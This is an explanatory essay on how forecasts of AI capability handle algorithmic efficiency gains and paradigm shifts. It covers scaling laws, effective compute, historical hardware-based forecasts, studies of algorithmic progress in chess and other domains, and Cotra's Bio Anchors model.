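# Gradual Algorithmic Progress and Paradigm Shifts in Forecasts of AI Capability

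## How efficiency gains enter a forecast

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) progress try to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as when they could do most of the work that people now do at a computer. Nobody can determine that date by examining present systems, so many forecasters start from something they can measure, the amount of computation that developers use to train a model. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and the amount developers use follows a trend.

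Training methods also improve, so a developer can usually match a model from a few years ago with a fraction of the computation its makers needed. A forecaster has to decide how fast that fraction will keep falling, and a common choice is a steady yearly rate. Critics reply that AI advances through changes of method that arrive at unpredictable times, which a steady rate cannot represent. Some also argue that leaving out these changes makes forecasts overestimate how much computation advanced AI will need, and therefore how long it will take to arrive. Judging either claim requires a few exactly defined quantities and the word "paradigm", which has no exact definition.

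### Compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it can be closely estimated from the number of adjustable values in the model (parameters, N) and the number of word fragments in its training text (tokens, D). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute ranges over many powers of ten, so forecasters count it in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

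A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. E is a floor that remains however large the model and its data become, because text is never wholly predictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β. If a developer splits compute optimally between N and D, the formula relates loss to compute alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the constants that Hoffmann's team fitted to get C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5. Halving the distance between L and the floor, E = 1.69, then takes about 90 times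 as much compute (2^6.5).

Those constants describe one way of training on one kind of data. A developer who changes the method gets a different curve.

### From a cheaper result to a larger budget

The compute-efficiency gain compares two such curves by measuring how many times as much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to estimate this gain for improvements that developers add after the main training, but the procedure suits any improvement. Researchers train one model with compute C and the old method, train another with the same C and the improvement, and record how well each performs. They then estimate C′, the compute at which the old method would match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C. Estimating C′ is the weak step, and researchers who rely on published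 test results can often give only a lower bound. If the improved model beats a larger model of the old type, the old method needs at least as much compute as the larger model took.

Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain result and a new method needs 10²⁴. The efficiency gain is 3. A developer who switches to the new method and still uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP gets a model that the old method could have matched only with 9 × 10²⁴. Forecasters call this larger figure effective compute. A post in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI defines it as the compute-efficiency gain times training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same idea as the increase in raw computation that would have given the same performance without algorithmic innovation.

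Effective compute appeals to forecasters because it combines money, chips and ideas in one measure. If a developer makes its algorithms three times as efficient and raises its budget tenfold, effective compute rises thirtyfold, and on a logarithmic scale the two contributions add. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, uses this approach. Investment produces effective compute, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can take over, and the extra output funds more investment. *GATE* lists among its limitations that it reduces all algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses improvements whose size varies with the scale of computation.

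The worked case uses a saving measured at the old level of performance to support a claim about a higher level, which nobody had reached at the time. Distillation, where developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows how this inference can fail. It can drastically cut the compute needed for a known result. But as the Epoch AI post points out, a developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to get beyond that model with another 10²⁵ FLOP, because the saving depends on the larger model already existing.

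### Parallel shifts and changes of slope

Picture a graph with training compute along the bottom, each step a factor of ten, and capability up the side. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build a capability score from the results of many standard tests and treat a single training recipe as a straight line on this graph:

S = k log C + b

Here S is the score, k is the slope (the number of points gained per order of magnitude of compute) and b is the height of the line. A new method that raises b by Δb and leaves k unchanged lifts the whole line. Because the line slopes, this is equivalent to shifting it left by Δb/k orders of magnitude, so the efficiency gain is 10^(Δb/k). This gain does not depend on C, so a measurement at one compute budget holds at every budget, and a method can be called "three times more efficient" without specifying one.

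If a method changes the slope k, its efficiency gain varies with compute. For example, if the old and new lines cross at 10²⁰ FLOP and the new slope is 1.2 times the old one, the new method at 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as the old one at 10²⁶. The table shows these hypothetical lines at different levels of compute, with a parallel shift of 3 for comparison.

| Compute spent with the new method | Gain under a parallel shift | Gain under the steeper slope |
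|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3 | 0.4 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 | 1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | 10 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 | 25 |

At scales below the crossing point, the new method is worse than the old one. For example, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, is less efficient than the older LSTM at small scales.

With a steeper slope, the size of the gain depends on the compute budget and on which method that budget is for. The tenfold figure applies to a developer who spends 10²⁵ FLOP on the new method. A developer who has been spending 10²⁵ FLOP on the old method, and wants only to keep the same result, can switch and cut compute by a factor of 6.8. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute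 C. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that a test at one scale is enough to measure a constant gain, whereas a varying gain requires tests at many scales.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on the choice of reference method. Suppose that developers multiply their budgets by ten and invent nothing. Their efficiency gain still grows by a factor of 1.6 when measured against the old line, because the lines are further apart at larger budgets, but it does not change when measured against the new line. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can therefore appear to progress exponentially or not at all. How much of the recorded progress comes from this effect is an empirical question. Ho, Denain and their co-authors assume parallel shifts in their own estimates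 and say that they lack the data to test the alternative.

### Steady growth and jumps

Let G(t) be the efficiency gain after t years over the methods of the starting date. In the gradual model its logarithm grows as a rate times time:

log G(t) = g t

With logarithms to base ten, g is in orders of magnitude per year, and the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 0.3/g years. A g of 0.3 therefore means one halving a year; published estimates of the actual reduction reach several-fold a year. If physical compute budgets grow by h orders of magnitude a year, effective compute grows by g + h. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues build the same assumption into the scaling law. They multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, and since C is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates sum to g. They also note that progress could instead change the exponents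 α and β, which would change the slope.

The jump model adds changes of method to that growth:

log G(t) = g t + Σ Jᵢ, summed over every change i whose date Tᵢ is no later than t

Neither the dates Tᵢ nor the sizes Jᵢ are known in advance. The sizes are positive, assuming developers do not adopt methods that make their models worse.

The two models can give the same central forecast. Suppose tenfold jumps arrive at random, once every five years on average. In the long run they add 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and a forecaster who estimated a steady rate from a long period with several jumps has already included that 0.2 in her g. Although her central estimate of efficiency is sound, her range is too narrow. Over ten years she should expect two jumps, but there is about a one in seven chance of none (a factor of 1) and about a one in seven chance of four or more (a factor of at least 10,000).

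But if the forecaster took her rate from a quiet period, or from a measure that misses the jumps, she will underestimate future efficiency on average, and a critic could have predicted the direction of this error. A period unusually rich in jumps would lead her to overestimate future efficiency. So whether a forecast errs in a predictable direction depends less on whether progress is smooth than on what went into the measured rate, and on whether future jumps will be about as frequent and as large as past ones.

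### What people mean by a paradigm shift

Each Jᵢ in the formula is a plain number, which assumes a parallel shift. Writers use the term "paradigm shift" less precisely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes shifts of the scaling curve from shifts of the paradigm, in which developers change what they scale or add a new type of scaling. The *Rosetta Stone* paper, by Ho and colleagues, calls the arrival of reasoning models both an algorithmic improvement and a paradigm shift. Writers use the term for at least three different events.

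One case is a new method with a steeper scaling slope, whose advantage over the old method grows with compute. Effective compute can express this gain, provided that the forecaster states the reference method and the compute budget. In the jump model, J then depends on compute, so a jump that looked negligible when it was discovered may become large as budgets rise.

Another is a new way to use compute. The main example is reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes them as revealing a new scaling law, in which performance improves with compute during use as well as during training. An analyst can represent this by adding a term to the straight line: S = k log C + m log R + b, where R is the compute that the model uses per answer.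 If m is half of k, a hundredfold increase in R raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in C, so the analyst can enter a compute-efficiency gain of 10. Effective compute can therefore represent the change, but only through this conversion. The figure of 10 holds for one choice of R, and it leaves out that the model needs that compute again for every answer. *GATE* avoids part of this difficulty by treating training compute and the compute for running models as separate inputs to automation.

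The word can also refer to a method that does what the old one could not do with any amount of compute. On the graph, the old curve flattens out below the level that the new method reaches, so a horizontal line at that level never meets it. C′ then does not exist, and the ratio C′/C cannot be calculated. Gundlach and colleagues say that the gain function may be undefined in such a case, or informally that the old method needs "infinite" compute. Effective compute cannot represent this change, so a forecaster has to handle it separately, for example with a probability that present methods will never reach the target. It is also hard to verify that a method has such a limit, because a flat curve and one that rises very slowly look alike over the range that is practical to test.

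In this last sense, paradigm shifts do not always make forecasts too pessimistic. If the target requires a method that does not yet exist, effective compute can pass the forecast threshold without the ability appearing, which makes the forecast date too early.

### Errors about compute and errors about dates

A forecaster who works with effective compute needs a requirement Q, the compute that the target would take with today's methods, and a starting budget C₀. In the gradual model the target arrives after

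T = (log Q − log C₀) / (g + h)

years. The calculation yields two predictions, the date and the physical compute of the training run that gets there. A larger efficiency gain lowers the compute that the run needs, and the Epoch AI post draws the usual inference that this could bring advanced AI much sooner. The inference holds if everything else in the formula stays put.

In another invented example, the forecaster sets Q at 10³⁰ FLOP and C₀ at 10²⁶, a gap of four orders of magnitude. She expects efficiency to close 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and budgets to close 0.5, so the target should arrive after five years, in a run of 10^28.5 FLOP. If a new method adds a full order of magnitude beyond the efficiency gains she expected, but budgets grow by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year because chips or money run short, the target arrives after six years, in a run of 10^27.2 FLOP. She would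 have overestimated the compute by a factor of 20, as critics of steady rates would have predicted, but her date would still have been a year too early.

She could also be right about efficiency but wrong about the date. If efficiency grows exactly as she assumed but budgets grow at 0.7 a year, a run of 10^28.8 FLOP reaches the target after four years, earlier than she predicted. That run uses twice the compute she predicted because the methods had one year less to improve.

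## Before 2020: forecasts from hardware and the record of older algorithms

Early forecasters of human-level AI estimated how fast a brain computes, then extrapolated the falling price of computation to find the year when a machine could match it. In the terms of the gradual model, they set the rate g to zero and took the requirement Q from biology. Their Q was a speed, the operations per second that a machine would need to run a mind, whereas training compute is a total number of operations.

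### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he compared its detection of edges and motion with computer vision programs that did roughly the same job, and concluded that a computer would need about 10⁹ operations a second to replace the retina. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain, which Moravec's *The Universal Robot* equates to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he then plotted the falling cost of computing and found that a $10,000 machine would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

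Some readers attach an earlier date to the book. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a fictional dialogue that attacks forecasts of this kind, has Moravec predict strong AI around 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that this was probably a misreading. The passage he quotes gives 2010 as a date for hardware, with a $10 million supercomputer reaching 10¹³ operations a second before then and a $1,000 personal computer doing so by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to expect transformative effects between those dates, with broad error bars. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed the book and reported that it predicts human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years and, apparently, machines that surpass people in every important way within 50.

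Hardware that met Moravec's original requirement of 10¹³ operations a second arrived earlier than forecast. Yudkowsky's dialogue dates this to 2008, but Moravec describes a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech assembled in 2004 for about $6 million and measured at over 10¹³ operations a second. No machine with human abilities followed. By then Moravec had raised his requirement tenfold, to 10¹⁴, because he now scaled by volume and brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. Computing costs had fallen faster than he expected, so the new requirement still implied a date of about 2030, now for a $1,000 machine.

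Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, argued against this view. He proposed to build robot intelligence up in small steps as computers improved, much as evolution had built animal intelligence, without waiting for a great theory. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running at 10¹⁴ operations a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after he expected such a machine to cost $1,000. Software thus entered his forecasts as a delay after the hardware date and did not lower the hardware requirement.

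The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher requirement and a faster trend. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and fits a curve to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent reaches 16 in 2023, so Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 machine would match a brain that year. The growth rate in the formula increases over time, so even large errors in estimating the brain's computation change the date very little. He also gives a figure of 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, and using that figure would delay the match only to about 2031.

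Kurzweil's theory included algorithms. The appendix lists the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into frequencies, alongside advances in circuits as something that multiplies computing power. But the data behind the curve measure only speed per dollar, so they leave out algorithmic gains. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, Kurzweil expects a machine to pass a Turing test by 2029, which leaves six years for software.

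Kurzweil also gave an argument that later defenders of steady rates could have used. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote that a method delivers exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a paradigm shift lets the growth continue. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such paradigm in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. If he was right, a series of paradigm shifts looks like a smooth trend over a long enough period. But his evidence came from 49 calculators and computers, so it could not establish that algorithms behave the same way.

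### Six domains

Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied some of the missing data in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She collected results from competitions, rating lists, record tables and software developers' own tests. Where programs had run on the same machines in successive years, she measured algorithmic progress directly by the change in their speed. Elsewhere, she subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from total progress.

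The table below splits game playing into chess and Go. Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A stone in Go is a unit of handicap. Satisfiability solvers look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Mixed integer programs are optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

| Domain | Progress that Grace reports | Part that hardware played |
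|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5–15% a year in competitions | Small; same machines in 2007 and 2009, newer ones in 2011 |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | Around half, on very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one stone a year over three decades | Around half |
| Factoring | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear; computing effort rose ten-thousandfold |
| Physics simulation | Exponential gains, at rates that vary by application | Roughly half |
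| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | None; the tests used modern hardware throughout |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, faster in some vision tasks | No separate estimate |

Grace concludes that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware across these domains, and that improvement was mostly incremental, following a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. According to Moravec, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 18 months in the 1980s. If algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed for a fixed result would have halved roughly every 18 to 36 months.

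That range probably overstates how fast algorithms improve in general. People write about problems that have seen fast progress, and two of the most impressive entries, physics simulation and mixed integer programming, drew attention partly because they had improved quickly. Grace trusts competitions more, since the organisers pick the problems before anyone knows the results. She adds that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones people care about.

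Her smooth averages also include some very uneven progress on individual problems. In the satisfiability competitions, the best time on a problem might barely change in two years or fall almost to zero, and on a few problems it became two to ten times longer. One test problem took a 1994 solver 311 seconds and a 1996 solver 0.02 seconds, about 15,000 times faster, while no solver from 1994 to 2008 could solve another. João Marques-Silva, who compiled the times for these test problems, chose the problems to show off progress, so they are weak evidence of the average rate, but they do show how abruptly progress on one problem can come.

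### Counting algorithm families

Grace's six domains were a small sample and were not chosen at random. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took a much wider sample from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each containing methods for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered its family's worst-case time complexity, which is how fast the number of operations grows with the input size, n. For example, a reduction from n² operations to n log n would count, but making the same method three times faster would not.

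Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced a method whose cost grew exponentially with one whose cost grew only as a power of n. The remainder lay in between, and whether they outpaced hardware depended on the size of the problem:

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
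|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the problem. The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items. For nearest-neighbour search (finding the stored item most similar to a given one), the total improvement is 15-fold with a hundred items and about 4 million-fold with a hundred million.

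Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as large but infrequent, unlike the smooth gains in hardware. The average algorithm family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. They do not calculate what share of all progress came in single large steps, and their method could not measure it, because a change of complexity class is always a step and they leave out the gradual tuning between such changes. Their transition rates do give a base rate for changes of complexity class. From 1940 to 2019, a method whose running time grew as n³ had a 1.55% chance per year of being replaced by one that grew as n², and the chance of going from n² to n was 0.5% per year.

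The maximum subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of a list with the largest sum, shows how an average rate of progress can hide a few large jumps. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a solution that took n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Within two years, he had found one that took n², and Michael Shamos had found one that took n log n. In 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that took only n. For a list of a million numbers, these three steps reduced the number of operations by factors of about 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20, or a trillionfold in all. Averaged over the forty years to 2017, that is one doubling a year, but nothing improved after 1982. A forecaster who extrapolated the rate from 1977 to 1982 would therefore have expected far too much.

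This evidence bears on AI only indirectly. Sherry and Thompson considered only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer, whereas training a neural network is an approximate method with no guaranteed optimum and no agreed complexity class. Sherry and Thompson also found that the discovery and improvement of algorithms slowed after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families. They suggest that some algorithms may already have been optimal, that the easy discoveries may have been made, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods. If the last explanation is right, progress in exact algorithms could have slowed while progress in AI sped up.

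### Chess at two levels of play

Chess is the best place to compare hardware and software directly, because old programs still run and modern ones can be run with limited computation. Christiano commissioned experiments from a researcher named Hippke and described the results in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. The experiments compared Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. Christiano avoided newer versions of Stockfish that evaluate positions with a neural network, because he wanted to measure the computation used during play and exclude computation developers had used beforehand.

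With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about 1/50 as much on compute as the winner did. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have spent far less than 1/1,000 as much. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software on a logarithmic scale, even though investment in software had grown much faster. When Christiano made the same comparison for the 2015 level of play, software contributed much more than hardware, because the old programs basically cannot be scaled up to that level.

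Hardware contributes the same amount in both comparisons, because a modern chip performs more operations per dollar by the same factor whichever program it runs. Software contributes the compute-efficiency gain, which depends on the performance level at which it is measured. The gain was 50-fold at the 1995 level, but it is enormous or perhaps undefined at the 2015 level, because Fritz's rating rises more and more slowly as its compute increases.

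Grace recounts an experiment from the 1970s that suggests why. Ken Thompson took versions of his chess program Belle that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched, and played them against each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 Elo points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. Another estimate in Grace's report is that each level requires about six times as much speed. An old program therefore gains less and less from each sixfold increase in speed.

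Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gave a rough formula for this, without constants. The rating is log(log C) + t, where C is the compute used and t is time, representing steady software gains. If hardware makes C grow as eᵗ, then log C equals t, and the rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The hardware term, 1/t, shrinks over time while the software term stays at 1, so hardware contributes more until t = 1 and software contributes more after that, although neither trend has changed pace.

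The formula also explains the two verdicts. Gaining a given number of rating points requires multiplying the logarithm of compute by a fixed factor. If a software advance adds as many points as doubling that logarithm, an old program starting from 10³ units of compute needs 10⁶ to match it, a thousandfold increase, while one starting from 10⁹ needs 10¹⁸, a billionfold increase, even though the rating gap between the old and new programs is the same in both cases.

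Even small disagreements about this slope greatly change the estimate of software progress. Grace reports that, on comparable hardware, the best program of 2013, Komodo, rated 256 points above the best program of 2006. Chess enthusiasts often credited a doubling of processor speed with 60 points, which would make seven years of software progress equivalent to about a 19-fold increase in speed. From one change of test machines, Grace estimated that a doubling added at most about 30 points. At 30 points, the same software progress is equivalent to a 370-fold increase.

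The 2015 comparison is the relevant one for forecasting AI, because the forecaster is in the position of a chess programmer in 1995, with current methods and a target that nobody has reached. Those methods may need an immense amount of compute to reach the target, or may be unable to reach it with any amount. Suppose she estimates that requirement and divides it by a measure of how much less compute new methods need to match old results, such as the 50-fold figure. She is then adjusting a requirement for high performance by a gain measured at low performance. If AI methods improve less and less with added compute, as chess programs do, she will overestimate the compute needed to reach the target.

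### Steady totals from uneven parts

Chess ratings rose smoothly from the 1960s until about 2007. On the main rating lists, almost all the progress from 2006 to 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when a program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. One list changed its test machines at the same time, which alone raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Grace could separate the effect of the new machines from that of the new program only because other lists had kept their hardware. So even in the smoothest series in her report, a forecast of steady progress would have been wrong for years at a time.

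One would expect the long smooth stretch if most improvements were small. A chess program combines many techniques for searching and judging positions, and progress in one can make up for slow progress in another. If tenfold jumps come at random times, once every five years on average, as in the earlier example, one standard deviation from average progress over a decade is a factor of 26. If the same average progress comes from an average of twenty gains of 26% per decade, also at random times, one standard deviation is a factor of 2.8. Only in the second case would a forecaster learn much about the next decade by looking at the previous one.

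Small improvements are one explanation for a steady total. Mark Xu suggested another in the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue, which is that each algorithm makes good use of compute up to some scale and then gives sharply diminishing returns. New algorithms extend the range, so performance can keep rising with compute as before. The researcher Carl Shulman made the related point that much software work adapts programs to newly available hardware. Algorithmic progress would then look steady because hardware progress is steady, and if growth in computing slowed, g would fall along with h. Forecasts that treat g and h as independent leave out this effect.

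Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, doubted that a single smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms. She asked whether the search methods of older chess programs could match AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, with any reasonable advantage in compute. Steiner pointed out that modern Stockfish beats older chess programs even on equal resources, except on computers too old to have the memory to load it. At least in chess, this counts against the idea that better algorithms only became possible with better machines, since much of that software could have run years earlier if anyone had known how to write it.

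None of these records measured how quickly the compute needed to train a neural network was falling. Grace's machine-learning data mostly measure accuracy, which cannot be converted into compute without further assumptions, and they end before deep learning had spread far. AI Impacts noted in its summary of her report that machine learning seemed to have progressed faster by 2017. Forecasters who wanted a rate for AI still had few other sources, and Grace's domains were one of Ajeya Cotra's two starting points when she chose a steady halving time for her 2020 forecast of transformative AI.

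## 2020: a forecast built on a steady halving time

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, released it as a draft. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

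Like Moravec and Kurzweil, Cotra based her estimate of the compute required on biology. But she estimated the compute needed to train a model as well as to run one, and she assumed the requirement would fall as algorithms improved. In the gradual model's terms, she replaced the single requirement Q with a probability distribution, set g above zero, and split h, the growth of compute budgets, into cheaper chips and higher spending.

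### From a brain to a date

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much to run at human speed. Existing networks suggested a ratio of roughly 30 FLOP per second for each parameter, so the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra then estimated the compute for training it:

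training FLOP = F × H × K P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K P^α is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than the model because she set α at about 0.8. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes for the model to get useful feedback on an attempt. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to found companies might get none for years. With F at 10¹⁶ and about 10¹³ examples, training takes about 10²⁹ FLOP with a one-second horizon and a thousand times as much with a 17-minute horizon.

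The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, so she made three versions of this estimate. She added three other estimates that use biology differently, and weighted each of the six "anchors" by her probability that it describes the approach that needs the least computation with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Assumption | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes while a person grows up, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10²⁸ |
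| Short horizon | Network somewhat larger than a brain, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% | 10³¹ |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10% | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | Same network, feedback within hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Same network, feedback within months or years | 15% | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Training takes what all animal nervous systems computed during evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
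| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor implies | 10% | No estimate |

Cotra also ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP in these distributions and discounted values up to 10²⁷. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already.

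Better algorithms lower the compute requirement each year. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected that figure to double every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy's output. Multiplying FLOP per dollar by the cost of that run gives the compute that someone could afford in a given year. The probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below this amount.

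### Six networks and one fixed target

Cotra took the rate at which algorithms improve mainly from Hernandez and Brown (2020). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Matching AlexNet meant including the right label among five guesses 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

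For each later network, the two OpenAI researchers counted the operations needed to process one training image. They multiplied this by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the data) and by the number of epochs the network took to match AlexNet. They mostly retrained open-source versions with standard settings, though the training figures for EfficientNet came from its designers. They measured about a dozen networks, and the six below each held the record for the least compute at some point.

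| Network | Year | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, for example, used more operations per epoch than AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many epochs. In total, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, which implies that it halved about every 16 months. Hardware at the original pace of Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

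Six data points cannot establish much regularity, though most researchers who saw the result found it surprisingly regular. GoogLeNet alone accounts for almost two-fifths of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale, and no network set a new record for about three years afterward. A constant rate fits the whole period reasonably well, but at several points it would have predicted the next two years badly.

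The advantage of a fixed target is that the estimate needs no extrapolated scaling law, because researchers have trained both networks in each comparison. The estimate still depends on details of training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. A 30-fold gain over seven years still implies a halving time of about 17 months. A smoother schedule for adjusting the size of each training step had a larger effect, often raising the measured efficiency of the later networks two- to fourfold.

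AlexNet's accuracy was also an easy target by 2019, and progress toward a harder target might have been faster. Hernandez and Brown tested this with the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network whose top five predictions included the right label 92.9% of the time. EfficientNet matched it about four years later with a tenth of the compute, which corresponds to the required compute halving every 17 months. This is some evidence that the rate did not depend heavily on the level of accuracy, but it covers only two levels on a single task.

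Whatever accuracy is chosen as the target, a series of this kind can start only once a system has reached it, so the series leaves out the advance that made the target reachable. AlexNet counts as 1 in the table, even though no earlier system had matched its accuracy and earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to do so. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, which could easily have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used to play Go equally well. They thought that new capabilities probably accounted for more algorithmic progress than the gains they could measure, and that 44-fold might therefore be a strong underestimate even for image classification.

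Nobody has built transformative AI, so applying the AlexNet rate to it raises the same difficulty as applying the 1995 chess gain to the 2015 level of play.

### Why Cotra chose a slower rate

Cotra wrote that, of the main components of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress," in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She started from the 16-month figure and from Christiano's reading of Grace's six domains, which implied a halving every 13 to 36 months. She chose a halving time of two or three years for every anchor except Lifetime.

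She gave several reasons for slowing the rate. Both sources covered narrow problems with well-defined benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimise directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not test whether a change reduced the compute needed to train one. They would have to make gains indirectly, for example by finding a better way to train language models that also happened to help with the larger task. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

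The point about direct optimisation is weaker than it looks, because researchers competing on ImageNet mainly sought accuracy at the end of training. Hernandez and Brown note that only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet's level of accuracy, and that tuning the later networks for that level could only have increased their gains. They also credit much of the improvement to techniques that do not depend heavily on the task, such as residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Such techniques could plausibly carry over to a transformative model without anyone optimising for one.

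Cotra's adjustment for multiple sub-problems makes sense if researchers are spread thinly over them or if one of them lags behind, but less sense if a single method improves all of them together. Suppose vision, language and motor control each take a third of the training compute. If researchers halve the compute needed for one, the total falls by only a sixth. If separate groups halve the compute needed for all three every 16 months, the total also halves every 16 months.

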